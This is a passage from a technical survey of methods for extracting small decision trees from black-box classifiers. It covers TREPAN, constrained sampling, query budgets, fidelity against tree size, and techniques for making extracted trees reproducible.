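where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at leaf *N* and fidelity is the agreement between tree and classifier on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs that leaf *N* gets wrong, which is also the most that splitting it could add to the tree's fidelity. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02. A leaf that only 5% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.025, so TREPAN splits it first.

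Growing the tree in this best-first order gives finer control over its size, which matters because the size is limited. It produces a sequence of trees, each one split larger than the last, and the thesis version returns the one with the highest fidelity on examples held out for this purpose. On six datasets, Craven found almost no difference in fidelity between best-first growth and adding a whole level at a time.

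To pass the test in step 5, a leaf must have at least *z*²(1 − ε)/ε examples, all with the same label, where ε is the share of other labels that the investigator will tolerate and *z* depends on the required confidence. With the 1996 settings of 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645 and the formula gives 52 examples. The formula is approximate, so a leaf where exactly 5% of inputs have another label passes with probability 0.95⁵², or about 7%, rather than 5%.

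### Splits that count conditions

TREPAN's splits can combine several features. An m-of-n split lists *n* conditions and sends an input down the "yes" branch if at least *m* of them hold. For example, a split might require at least two of chest pain, high blood pressure, and age over 60. An ordinary tree needs five splits to express that rule, and 19 to express "at least 3 of 5". M-of-n splits suit neural networks because a unit that adds up equally weighted yes/no inputs and compares the total with a threshold computes an m-of-n rule.

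There are too many possible m-of-n splits to try them all, so TREPAN starts with the single condition that has the highest information gain, a measure similar to the reduction in Gini impurity but based on entropy. It then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, so "2 of *a*, *b*" can become "2 of *a*, *b*, *c*" or "3 of *a*, *b*, *c*". The thesis version accepts a change only if it divides the examples in a significantly different way.

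Generating inputs below an m-of-n split is harder because there are several ways to satisfy the split. Craven gives the example of a leaf whose path requires *x*₁ above 0.4 and at least one of "*x*₁ below 0.6" and "*x*₂ true". Here *x*₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and *x*₂ is true half the time. Given that *x*₁ is above 0.4, the last two conditions have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one of them with probability proportional to these values (2/5 and 3/5), makes it hold, and draws the rest freely.

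In the example, 40% of TREPAN's inputs satisfy both conditions (2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3), compared with 25% of independently drawn inputs that reach the leaf ((1/3 × 1/2) / (2/3)). TREPAN's inputs therefore do not follow the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although Craven describes them that way. Too many of them satisfy more conditions than the leaf requires, which can distort the choice of splits further down the tree.

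TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two m-of-n splits on one path. Without this rule, finding even one input that satisfies the whole path could be a hard logic problem.

These splits make trees shorter but not always easier to read. In the thesis, TREPAN's trees for recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) averaged 11.7 splits and 105.5 references to features, or about nine conditions per split. C4.5's trees had seven ordinary splits.

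*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that m-of-n splits also make TREPAN harder to use on problems with many features. One reason may be running time. In Craven's analysis, the worst-case time to expand a node grows with the cube of the number of features when the tree uses m-of-n splits, but only linearly when it uses ordinary splits. Several later variants have gone back to ordinary splits. Dancey and colleagues, for example, kept TREPAN's sampling and grew a CART tree from the results.

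### What TREPAN achieved

Craven and Shavlik first tested TREPAN on four datasets, using small neural networks as the black boxes and limiting each tree to 15 splits. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, recognise promoters, find protein-coding regions of DNA, and predict the party of US Congress members from their votes.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits: C4.5 | Splits: TREPAN |
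|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. The margins depend on the set-up. In Craven's thesis, TREPAN reached 83.2% on heart disease, and its lead over C4.5 was 8.6 percentage points instead of 10.8.

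The table does not show where the advantage came from, because TREPAN differed from C4.5 in using the network's labels, synthetic inputs and m-of-n splits. The splits alone cannot explain the advantage, because ID2-of-3, which also uses m-of-n splits but trains on the true labels, was less accurate than TREPAN on all four datasets.

Craven's thesis tested TREPAN's parts separately on six datasets. Without synthetic inputs, fidelity was clearly lower for heart disease, promoters and a task on stress in English words. It hardly changed for voting and protein coding, where the training set is already large. For the telephone faults, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% without synthetic inputs. Craven attributes the increase to strong dependencies between the features of the telephone data, which TREPAN's generator did not reproduce.

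Re-estimating the distributions at each leaf made almost no difference on any of the six datasets, although it should have helped with such dependencies. For the telephone faults, uniform sampling gave much worse trees than TREPAN's usual generator. The number of examples at a deep node therefore matters less than whether they resemble real cases, which agrees with what Arzamasov and colleagues found for datasets generated in advance.

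TREPAN also extracted a tree from a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether a lift should stop or continue. The tree had four splits and made the same decision as the network 89.4% to 91.9% of the time under three traffic patterns, although its training examples came from only one of them. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally, so they probably mattered little, even though they count as much as serious errors in the fidelity figure.

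### Sampling from a fitted mixture

The telephone result shows that the generator needs to capture dependencies between features and still produce inputs for a deep node. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training inputs. Features are independent within each Gaussian, but the mixture can still represent correlations. For example, one Gaussian might describe young applicants with few years of work, and another older applicants with many.

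Their trees use ordinary splits, so the conditions on a path reduce to a lower limit *s*ᵢ and an upper limit *t*ᵢ for each feature *i*. The sampler first adjusts the weight of each component *j* according to how often its inputs fall within the limits:

new weight of *j* ∝ φⱼ × Πᵢ [ Φ((*t*ᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((*s*ᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) ]

Here φⱼ is the component's original weight, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are its mean and standard deviation for feature *i*, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The sampler then picks a component using the new weights and draws each feature from a normal distribution truncated at the two limits, so every input it draws reaches the node.

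Suppose two components have equal weight. One is centred on 25-year-olds with 5 years of work and the other on 50-year-olds with 25 years, and years of work have a standard deviation of 5 in both. At a node that requires more than 20 years of work, 0.13% of the young component and 84% of the older one qualify. The new weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%, so almost all the generated applicants are around 50. If the sampler had drawn ages from the overall distribution, half the applicants would have been around 25.

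The algorithm estimates the best split at each leaf from *n* new inputs, then makes the split with the highest gain. Gain is the reduction in Gini impurity multiplied by the share of all inputs that reach the leaf. In the loan example, splitting the high-income applicants by debt reduces impurity from 0.5 to zero for 30% of applicants, a gain of 0.15. TREPAN instead ranks leaves by the errors they contain, even if no split can remove those errors.

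### The convergence theorem

With unlimited samples, the algorithm would grow an ideal greedy tree, *T**, which makes each choice from exact probabilities instead of estimates. The loan tree worked out by hand is *T** for a uniform generating distribution. Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree *T* converges to *T**. For any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of samples *n* large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

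P( *T*(*x*) = *T**(*x*) ) ≥ 1 − ε

where *x* comes from the fitted distribution.

The proof compares the paths that inputs take down both trees. As *n* grows, each estimated threshold approaches the threshold in *T**, so only the inputs in a thin band between the two take different branches. The band contains few inputs because the theorem assumes a bounded density. Errors near the root also affect the estimates lower down, but all these errors shrink towards zero. Once they are small enough, matching leaves in the two trees have the same label.

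The theorem also assumes that every node of *T** has a single best split. The earlier classifier, which approves applicants over 30 with more than 10 years of work, breaks this assumption on uniform inputs because the age and work splits tie at the root. Bastani and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely in practice. But when two splits are nearly tied, picking the better one reliably takes a very large sample, and the theorem does not give the required sample size.

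A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares the extracted tree with *T** and not with the classifier. Suppose a classifier approves applicants who meet at least three of five independent conditions, each met with probability very close to one half, and the tree is limited to three levels of splits. *T** can then test three conditions on each path. A quarter of applicants meet all three or none, and the tree labels them correctly. For the rest, the decision depends on the two untested conditions, and the tree's label is wrong a quarter of the time. *T** therefore has a fidelity of about 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 81%, and more queries cannot improve it. A single 3-of-5 split would match the classifier exactly.

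*T** may not even be the best tree of its size, because its splits are greedy. *T** also depends on the fitted mixture, so if the mixture describes the real population badly, the extracted tree converges to a tree for the wrong population.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample size and a guarantee of fidelity to the classifier itself. The guarantee requires that the family of trees being considered include one that matches the classifier exactly, which a small tree rarely does.

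### Fidelity in practice

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART on 12 problems. On the six classification tasks, they measured fidelity with the F₁ score, treating the black box's labels as the truth. F₁ combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the tree finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Records | Black box | F₁, extracted tree | F₁, CART |
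|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The extracted trees also did better on the other six problems, four of which were predicting numbers and two controlling a simulated system. The results are medians over 20 random splits of the data, without error ranges, so a single gap as small as 0.003 is weak evidence. The extracted trees' consistent advantage is better evidence, although several problems share a dataset. The largest gap in the table is on the smallest dataset, where CART has the fewest examples and extra queries should help most.

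They also compared the new method with born-again trees on predicting diabetes risk from 384 features and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Both methods drew inputs from the same Gaussian mixture, but the born-again method used rejection sampling, which discards inputs that do not reach a given node, so it could not produce many new examples deep in the tree. The new method had higher fidelity at every tree size, and its trees varied less between runs. Because both methods used the same mixture, these results are fairly direct evidence for the benefit of sampling under a node's constraints. The comparison did not include TREPAN, which also samples this way.

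Small differences in fidelity can have large effects when the black box controls something. In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same team extracted trees of 31 nodes from the pole-balancing policy. The team's tree agreed with the policy on 86.8% of test states, and CART's tree on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the team's tree received an estimated reward of 190.0, close to the policy's 200.0, while CART's received 35.6. One likely reason is that each wrong move changes the states that follow, so the trees soon reach states that are rare in the test set.

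### A limited number of queries

Sampling at every node can take many queries. A TREPAN tree with 31 splits has 63 nodes, so a minimum of 10,000 examples at each could require more than 600,000 queries. Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu (2018), in *Data Mining with Algorithmic Transparency*, point out that some queries cost money, as credit reports do, and that a company may treat frequent queries as suspicious. They limit the number of queries to 10% of the number of examples used to train the black box.

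Zhou and colleagues' method, SVM-DT REAL, chooses one query at a time from a pool of unlabelled inputs. It trains a decision tree and a support vector machine (SVM) on the labels collected so far. An SVM is a classifier that separates classes with as wide a margin as possible. The SVM identifies the inputs nearest its boundary, where the black box's label is least certain. They use an SVM for this because adding one example to a small training set can change a decision tree a great deal.

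From the uncertain inputs, the method picks the one that fits most clearly into an existing leaf of the tree. The probability that input *x* belongs to leaf α is

P(*x* → α) = exp(−β *d*(*x*, μ_α)) / Σⱼ exp(−β *d*(*x*, μⱼ))

where μ_α is a typical example from leaf α, *d* is the distance between two inputs, and β controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. With three leaves and β = 1, an input at distances 1, 3 and 3 belongs to the nearest leaf with probability 0.79. For an input at distance 2 from all three, the highest probability is only 0.33. The method queries the first of these inputs because it is less likely to make the tree grow a new leaf.

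Preferring inputs that would not force a new leaf is risky, because an input that would force one may reveal a rule the tree has missed. The tree could therefore stay small because of how the queries were chosen, and not because the classifier is simple. Measuring fidelity on separate test data provides a check.

The next table averages the published results over five kinds of black box. The baseline, query-by-bagging, trains several trees on different subsets of the labelled data and queries the black box on the inputs where they disagree most.

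| Dataset | Most queries allowed | Baseline: leaves | Baseline: fidelity | SVM-DT REAL: leaves | SVM-DT REAL: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 68 | 5.1 | 91.4% | 4.1 | 90.9% |
| Fetal heart traces | 106 | 5.5 | 93.0% | 4.5 | 90.8% |
| Phishing websites | 122 | 8.8 | 91.2% | 7.6 | 91.3% |
| Smartphone activity | 257 | 9.3 | 78.0% | 9.8 | 78.0% |

About 91% fidelity from around a hundred queries is a good result. On the first three datasets, the method's trees had about one leaf fewer than the baseline's. On the fetal heart traces, its fidelity was lower than the baseline's for four of the five black boxes, by as much as 4.5 percentage points, although Zhou and colleagues describe the two methods' fidelity as comparable. On the smartphone data, which have 562 features and six classes, the method's trees had no fewer leaves than the baseline's, and both methods disagreed with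 the black box on more than a fifth of cases.

The tests also drew their queries from real records set aside from the same dataset, so every input was realistic. An investigator may not have such records in practice. With synthetic inputs, some of the small number of queries would be used on impossible cases.

### A tree grown from a language model's answers

A tree can also grow while the black box is in use, from queries about situations as they arise. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) describes such a system for a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck behind obstacles. Every two seconds, a supervisor receives a report on the robot and chooses an action, such as planning a new route, waiting, calling a human or continuing. The tree supplies the action if it has a trusted rule for the report. Otherwise, the system queries GPT-6 Luna, a large language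 model, and stores the answer in the tree.

The system reduces each report to 13 features in a fixed order and groups numbers into ranges such as "stopped for at least 4 seconds". A new rule normally uses only the first three features: whether the robot is deliberately holding its position, how long it has been stopped, and what blocks its route. When an existing rule covers a report but the language model's answer differs from the rule's, the system splits the rule at the first feature on which the old and new reports differ.

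Suppose the model first outputs "plan a new route" for a report of a stopped robot facing a fixed obstacle. Later, it outputs "call a human" for a report with the same first three features. If the two reports differ on the fourth feature, which records whether any route to the goal exists, the rule splits into two: plan a new route if one exists, and call a human if not. The system relies on a rule once the model has given the same output in two separate runs of the robot.

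TREPAN would choose such a split by comparing many candidates on at least 1,000 examples. Here, a single contradictory answer triggers a split, and the order of the features determines which one. This saves queries, but an inconsistent answer from the language model can create a meaningless split. Ceder and colleagues reduce this risk by using the model's most deterministic setting and by no longer trusting a path after three contradictions.

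The system also removes rules that do not help. After each run, it replays the simulation with one of the supervisor's actions replaced by "continue". If the robot arrives just as soon or sooner, the action was unnecessary or harmful. The system removes a rule after ten such results, provided the action was needed in at most one replay in ten. In all three training runs, this removed a rule to wait for any pedestrian on the route. The rule had seemed successful because pedestrians usually walk on anyway.

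Over 200 training layouts, calls to the language model fell from 1.8 per layout in the first 25 to 0.1 in the last 25. Each training run used 73 to 81 calls in total. Ceder and colleagues then tested the finished trees, without the language model, on 20 new layouts where the robot's controller always failed on its own. The three trees handled 18, 19 and 18 of them correctly, by reaching the goal or calling a human when there was no way through. Hand-written rules handled 18. The language model, queried every two seconds, handled 16, 15 and 18.

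The trees probably did better than the model partly because they were faster. The model's decisions took effect about eight control steps after the report, and the tree's after one. The trees also differ from the model by design, since the system removes some of the rules it learned from the model. After one such removal, the model sometimes gave the same answer again. Ceder and colleagues report how often the robot succeeded but not how often the tree and the model chose the same action, so the tree's fidelity to the model is unknown.

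The thresholds in the tree are also a poor guide to how the model decides. Most of them come from tests that Ceder and colleagues wrote into the model's instructions, and they added the rest by hand. If the model treated three seconds of standing still differently from two, the tree could not show the difference, because both fall in the same range.

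## Training a small tree and getting the same one twice

After regenerating the data, an investigator still has to decide what the tree should predict, how to search for the tree and how large it may grow. These choices affect how closely the tree matches the classifier and whether repeating the procedure with fresh synthetic inputs produces the same tree.

### Labels or probabilities

Many classifiers return a probability for each class as well as a label, and a tree can be trained on either. Gini impurity can be computed from probabilities by using the average probability of each class at a node in place of the class share. Suppose half the applicants at a node have an approval probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. The classifier approves them all, so the node is pure for a tree trained on labels, and the tree stops there. The average probability is 0.75, which gives an impurity of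 0.375. Separating the two groups lowers the impurity to 0.33, so a tree trained on probabilities would split the node.

The extra split is useful to someone who wants to know where the classifier is unsure, but unnecessary for someone who only wants its decisions, because both leaves give the same answer. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) train on probabilities in *Approximation Trees* and mention this case as a reason to stop splitting early.

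Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels can also reduce sampling noise. Near the decision boundary, a small change in the input flips the label but might only move the probability from 0.49 to 0.51. If the classifier approves half the inputs at a node, the labels (counted as 0 and 1) have a standard deviation of 0.5, while probabilities that all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

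*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that put a small additive model in each leaf instead of a single class or number. Such a tree may need fewer splits, but its reader has to understand a formula at the end of every path. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) uses soft splits, which send each input down both branches with different weights. The resulting tree lacks the list of yes/no conditions that makes an ordinary tree easy to follow.

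### Greedy and optimal search

Greedy learners such as CART can fail when two features matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier approves applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, income above 50 and debt above 10, with income uniform between 0 and 100 and debt uniform between 0 and 20. It approves half the applicants at every level of income and at every level of debt. No first split reduces impurity, so a greedy learner picks whichever split happens to look best in its sample. A search over all trees with two levels of splits would find one that matches the classifier exactly, by splitting on income at 50 and then on debt at 10 on both sides.

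Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe greedy tree growing as a heuristic. Exact methods search for the best tree of a given size and can prove that no better one exists, but the number of possible trees makes this difficult. A tree with three full levels has seven splits, so with 30 features there are 30⁷, or about 22 billion, ways to assign features to the splits before choosing any thresholds. Exact solvers can rule out most of these without checking them individually. According to Vidal and Ferry, solvers for one common type of optimisation problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware, but scale remains a challenge. The problem is worse for surrogates because their training sets can have hundreds of thousands of rows.

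An exact search does not guarantee the same tree twice either, because the tree it finds is optimal only for the sample it received. Vidal and Ferry stress that many models often perform almost equally well while relying on different features, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If several small trees match the classifier about equally well, a new sample can change which one the search selects.

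### Fidelity and tree size

A tree with *d* levels of splits has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so 8 for three levels and 64 for six. An investigator can limit the levels or leaves in advance, or grow a large tree and then prune the splits that contribute least. Pruning afterwards is safer than rejecting every split with a small gain. In the example where exactly one condition must hold, the income split gains nothing by itself but makes the debt splits below it perfect. If both leaves under a split give the same class, pruning that split changes no labels.

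Regenerated labels contain no noise to overfit, so the main reason to limit a surrogate's size is to make it easier to read. Di Castro and Bertini (2019) show in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* how much a limit reduces fidelity. They fitted trees of increasing depth to several black boxes trained on credit-risk data from the company FICO.

| Black box | 6 levels | 8 levels | 10 levels | Full fidelity |
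|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 111 nodes, 94.0% | 235 nodes, 97.6% | 337 nodes, 99.6% | 353 nodes, 100% |
| Linear discriminant | 113 nodes, 95.4% | 221 nodes, 98.8% | 259 nodes, 99.8% | 271 nodes, 100% |
| Neural network | 101 nodes, 94.2% | 203 nodes, 97.7% | 291 nodes, 99.3% | 325 nodes, 100% |

For the nearest-neighbour classifier, raising fidelity from 94% to 100% took 242 more nodes, over twice as many as reaching 94% took. Di Castro and Bertini mention no held-out inputs for these figures, so the table probably overstates fidelity on new inputs, especially for the largest trees. The size needed also varies widely between problems. Averaged over black boxes, full fidelity took 13 nodes on iris data, 32 on cancer data and 319 on demographic data. Some functions need very large trees no matter how the investigator searches for them.

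There is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable. The 111-node tree has 56 leaves, so it gives 56 rules with up to six conditions each. Di Castro and Bertini point out that the same feature can also appear at several levels, so a reader has to collect its thresholds from different parts of the tree. Their software lets the user collapse branches and see how much fidelity falls.

Trees meant to be read as a whole are usually much smaller. Bastani and colleagues showed their readers a tree with 31 nodes (15 splits), and Renard and colleagues allowed at most 10 nodes. About 15 splits is a sensible upper limit for someone who wants to understand the whole tree. With 50 leaves or more, a reader can still follow one applicant's path, but the tree is closer to a look-up table than a summary.

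When the black box is a random forest, there can also be a statistical reason to stop splitting. A forest trained on different cases would give somewhat different predictions, and the variation among the original forest's trees can be used to estimate how different. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker test whether the forest's predictions within a node vary by more than this. If not, further splits may only describe chance features of the training data.

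On 500 simulated datasets in which the true pattern needed a single split, the test supported that split in all but three cases and never supported another. On real data about depression and about reoffending, the trees reached their size limit before the test gave any reason to stop, so the forests contained more structure than the small trees could show. An auditor may want to keep splitting even when the test no longer supports it, because a forest in use applies chance patterns from its training data to real people.

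### Grouping related features

A small tree has room for few features, and when several measure nearly the same thing, the learner's choice among them is close to arbitrary. In Renard and colleagues' unemployment data, one branch of a TREPAN tree tested growth in civilian employment, and the opposite branch tested growth in the number of employees outside farming. The two are so highly correlated that either could replace the other, so the difference between the branches is not good evidence that the forest uses different indicators in the two situations.

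Renard and colleagues' Concept Tree groups such features into concepts, with each feature belonging to exactly one. Each split is an m-of-n split, as in TREPAN, and uses features from a single concept. At each node, the algorithm finds the best split within each concept and uses the one with the highest information gain. The reader can first see that a split concerns, say, the labour market, and then look up the individual indicators.

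The groups can come from experts or from the data. The documentation of the unemployment dataset sorts its 134 indicators into eight categories, including housing, prices, and money and credit. The automatic version adds a feature to a group only if its absolute correlation with every member is at least 0.9.

The next table gives fidelity to the forest, with standard deviations over five test folds.

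| Most conditions per split | Expert concepts | Correlation concepts | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% ± 9 | 71% ± 6 | 74% ± 7 |
| 3 | 76% ± 4 | 75% ± 5 | 72% ± 6 |
| 5 | 73% ± 2 | 71% ± 8 | 71% ± 4 |

Grouping by expert category seems to lower fidelity when each split has one condition, but makes no clear difference with three or five. The variation between folds is too large to rank the methods. Renard and colleagues suspect that a rule inherited from TREPAN, which lets each concept appear only once on a path, is too strict and may reduce fidelity.

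The claim that Concept Trees are easier to understand rests on an economic expert's judgement, not a test with readers. The claim is plausible for the top of the tree. Eight of the nine indicators in the first three nodes of the TREPAN tree concerned the labour market. A reader had to work that out from the indicators' names, while the Concept Tree displayed it.

### Why the tree changes

Whenever two candidate splits have nearly equal gain, whether because of correlated features or for another reason, a new sample can reverse their ranking. The learner then divides the inputs differently, which can change every split below. The two resulting trees may agree on almost every label but explain the classifier differently.

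It is possible to estimate how many inputs make the choice reliable. Let Δ be the true difference in gain between split A, the better one, and split B. The learner sees only an estimate of Δ. In a large sample, this estimate behaves like an average of one contribution per input, because Gini impurity is a smooth function of class shares and the shares are averages. If the contributions have standard deviation σ, the estimate from *n* inputs has standard deviation σ/√*n*. Split A comes out ahead reliably when Δ is at least *z* times that:

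Δ ≥ *z*σ/√*n*, and therefore *n* ≥ (*z*σ/Δ)²

Here *z* is the confidence multiplier. With σ = 0.5, Δ = 0.01 and *z* = 1.96, the ratio is 98 and *n* is about 9,600. Split B still wins in about 2.5% of samples of that size. It wins in about 26% of samples of only 1,000 inputs.

Because Δ is squared, a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many inputs, or about 960,000. These inputs must all reach the node, which is another reason to sample under the constraints of the path. The formula covers only one rival split at one node. As Zhou, Zhou and Hooker note, a tree with 31 splits, each of which repeats 95% of the time, repeats as a whole only about 20% of the time (0.95³¹).

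Bastani and colleagues measured the effect on their forest for diabetes risk. They extracted ten trees with their own method and ten with the born-again method, then compared every pair of trees from the same method and calculated the share of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold.

| Inputs *n* | Bastani and colleagues' method | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
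| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

With ten times as many inputs, a learner can distinguish gaps about three times smaller (√10 ≈ 3.2), which fits the moderate rise from 0.52 to 0.67. Even then, a third of the nodes differed between two runs on the same forest. Born-again trees hardly improved, because rejection sampling produces few inputs for the deeper nodes.

### Sampling until the best split is clear

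The approximation trees of Zhou, Zhou and Hooker let each node have as many inputs as its choice of split requires. At every node, the algorithm does the following:

1. List the candidate splits, using only thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the real records that reach the node.
2. Draw a batch of synthetic inputs for the node by adding noise to those records, and query the black box.
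3. Find the split with the highest gain. For each rival, estimate the probability that a fresh batch of the same size would put the rival ahead.
4. If these probabilities add up to less than a tolerance α, make the split. Otherwise, draw more inputs and return to step 3.

The sum in step 4 is an upper limit on the probability that any rival would win. The algorithm drops rivals that are clearly worse, and accepts the current best split if the number of inputs reaches a cap.

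Step 3 requires twice as many inputs as the formula above. The investigator has only an estimate of Δ from the first batch, and a second batch would have its own error. The difference between the two estimates has variance 2σ²/*n*, so *n* ≈ 2(*z*σ/Δ)², or about 19,200 inputs in the example.

The algorithm chooses how many inputs to draw using the fact that the gap, measured in standard deviations, grows in proportion to √*n*. Suppose 1,000 inputs leave a 0.2 probability of a different choice, and the tolerance is 0.1. These probabilities correspond to gaps of 0.84 and 1.28 standard deviations, so the next sample size is 1,000 × (1.28/0.84)², or about 2,300. The estimates change as the sample grows, so the algorithm may need several rounds.

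Zhou, Zhou and Hooker first used simulated data with five features and a true pattern close to a decision tree. They trained one random forest and extracted a five-layer tree from it 100 times. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the cap was a million inputs per node. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs, and raising the cap from 10,000 to a million barely changed that.

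They then repeated the test on eight real datasets, with trees of up to 31 splits and a cap of 500,000 inputs per node. The baseline drew one sample, nine times the size of the training set, and used it for the whole tree. Two trees counted as the same only if all their features and thresholds matched.

| Dataset | Fixed sample: different trees in 100 runs | Fixed sample: runs giving the commonest tree | Approximation trees: different trees in 100 runs | Approximation trees: runs giving the commonest tree |
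|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Car | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart traces | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

On five of the eight datasets, the baseline never produced the same tree twice, which is a warning about common practice. The comparison is weaker evidence for the statistical test, because the baseline had far fewer inputs. On the depression data it had 4,500 for the whole tree, while the test could use up to 500,000 for each split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker expect that the baseline would do about as well if it had at least as many inputs at every node. The test's advantage is that it adds queries only where the choice of split is close. A tree with 31 splits could still take 15.5 million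 queries if every split reached the cap.

The depression data come from 836 people who answered an 88-question survey. With the most common tree, a person answers at most five questions, and the result matches the forest's 90% of the time, so a psychiatrist could use the tree for a quick first screening. Instability matters less in that role, because Zhou, Zhou and Hooker argue that a tree used to make decisions is a valid explanation of them even if chance partly determined its structure. Reproducibility becomes essential when the tree is supposed to explain the forest.

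The 2024 journal version of *Approximation Trees* adds a test with a small neural network as the black box. A higher cap, which allows more queries, again produced fewer different trees. On the real datasets, changing the cap had no effect on accuracy or fidelity.

### Choosing between whole trees

Testing one split at a time has a weakness, because each test depends on the splits above it. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) compare complete trees instead. They grow 100 candidate trees on 100 synthetic samples and group those that use the same features in the same positions, whatever their thresholds. They then take the best tree from each group and compare how well these trees match the black box on a new sample. If no tree is clearly best, they increase the sample size and start again. The required size follows the same formula, *n* >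 2(*z*σ/Δ)², except that Δ is now the difference in average error between two trees.

Their black boxes were random forests, the trees had at most three levels, and the samples grew from 1,000 to at most 100,000 inputs. They ran each method 100 times and recorded how often the most common structure appeared.

| Dataset | 1,000 inputs, no test | Whole-tree test | Approximation trees |
|---|---|---|---|
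| Mammographic masses | 44% | 100% | 80% |
| Breast cancer | 11% | 94% | 14% |

The whole-tree test clearly made these small trees more repeatable. The 14% for approximation trees probably reflects the settings as well as the method, because they had produced the same tree in 69 of 100 runs on breast cancer data with a cap of 500,000 inputs per node. This dataset is also difficult partly because the most common trees split on the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which measure nearly the same thing.

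The whole-tree method did not make deeper, seven-level trees noticeably more stable on the breast cancer data. This was because many different tree structures matched the forest almost equally well, and telling them apart would have taken more inputs than Zhou, Xu and Hooker could process.

The generating distribution also affects stability. Three-level trees were more repeatable when the researchers sampled each feature independently than when they used the more realistic generator. They attribute this to independent sampling covering more of the input space, including combinations that rarely occur in practice, where rival trees differ more. An investigator could therefore make a tree more stable by using unrealistic inputs to choose between candidate trees.

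### Repeating each split and taking a vote

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, stabilise the splits in their tree, KDDT, by repeated sampling. At each node, they draw about 100 fresh samples and find the best split in each one. KDDT then uses the feature that most often gives the best split, with that feature's most common threshold. The share of samples in which that feature gives the best split also shows how stable the choice is.

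A majority vote across samples can choose reliably between two features even when they are fairly close. If feature A beats feature B in 60% of samples, it wins a majority of 100 samples about 98% of the time. Pooling the 100 samples and choosing once would be slightly more reliable, at over 99%, but it would not show how often A lost.

Lu and Lee apply the vote only to the splits at the top of the tree that a person will read. Below these, an ordinary learner grows large subtrees solely to match the black box. To decide where the readable part ends, they calculate each split's share of the tree's total reduction in impurity or error. For example, the investigator can keep adding readable splits until they account for 70% of the total. Any fidelity or accuracy figure for the combined tree therefore depends partly on subtrees that nobody is meant to read.

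They also prove that a split converges to the best one as the sample grows, if the best split is unique, the inputs are uniform and the search is greedy. For a feature that ranges from *a* to *b*, they give an approximate 95% interval for the threshold of ±3(*b* − *a*)/(2(*n* − 1)). With incomes between 0 and 100 and 10,000 inputs, that is ±0.015. The interval had the right coverage in a test on a step function of one feature. But the proof replaces the black box with its average over the other features, and in a real sample those features vary at random. The interval doesn't account for that source of error, so it is probably too narrow for most black boxes.

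In a simulation, Lu and Lee trained a random forest on 50 points from a complicated function of two features and extracted a tree with nine readable splits. The same feature was chosen in 97% of the samples at one split and in all of them at the other eight. Over 100 repetitions, KDDT had a median squared error of 12.14 against the true function, versus 20.32 for a tree trained directly on the 50 points. These errors measure accuracy, not fidelity to the forest. The simulation is also an easy test of stability, because there are only two features to choose from at each split.

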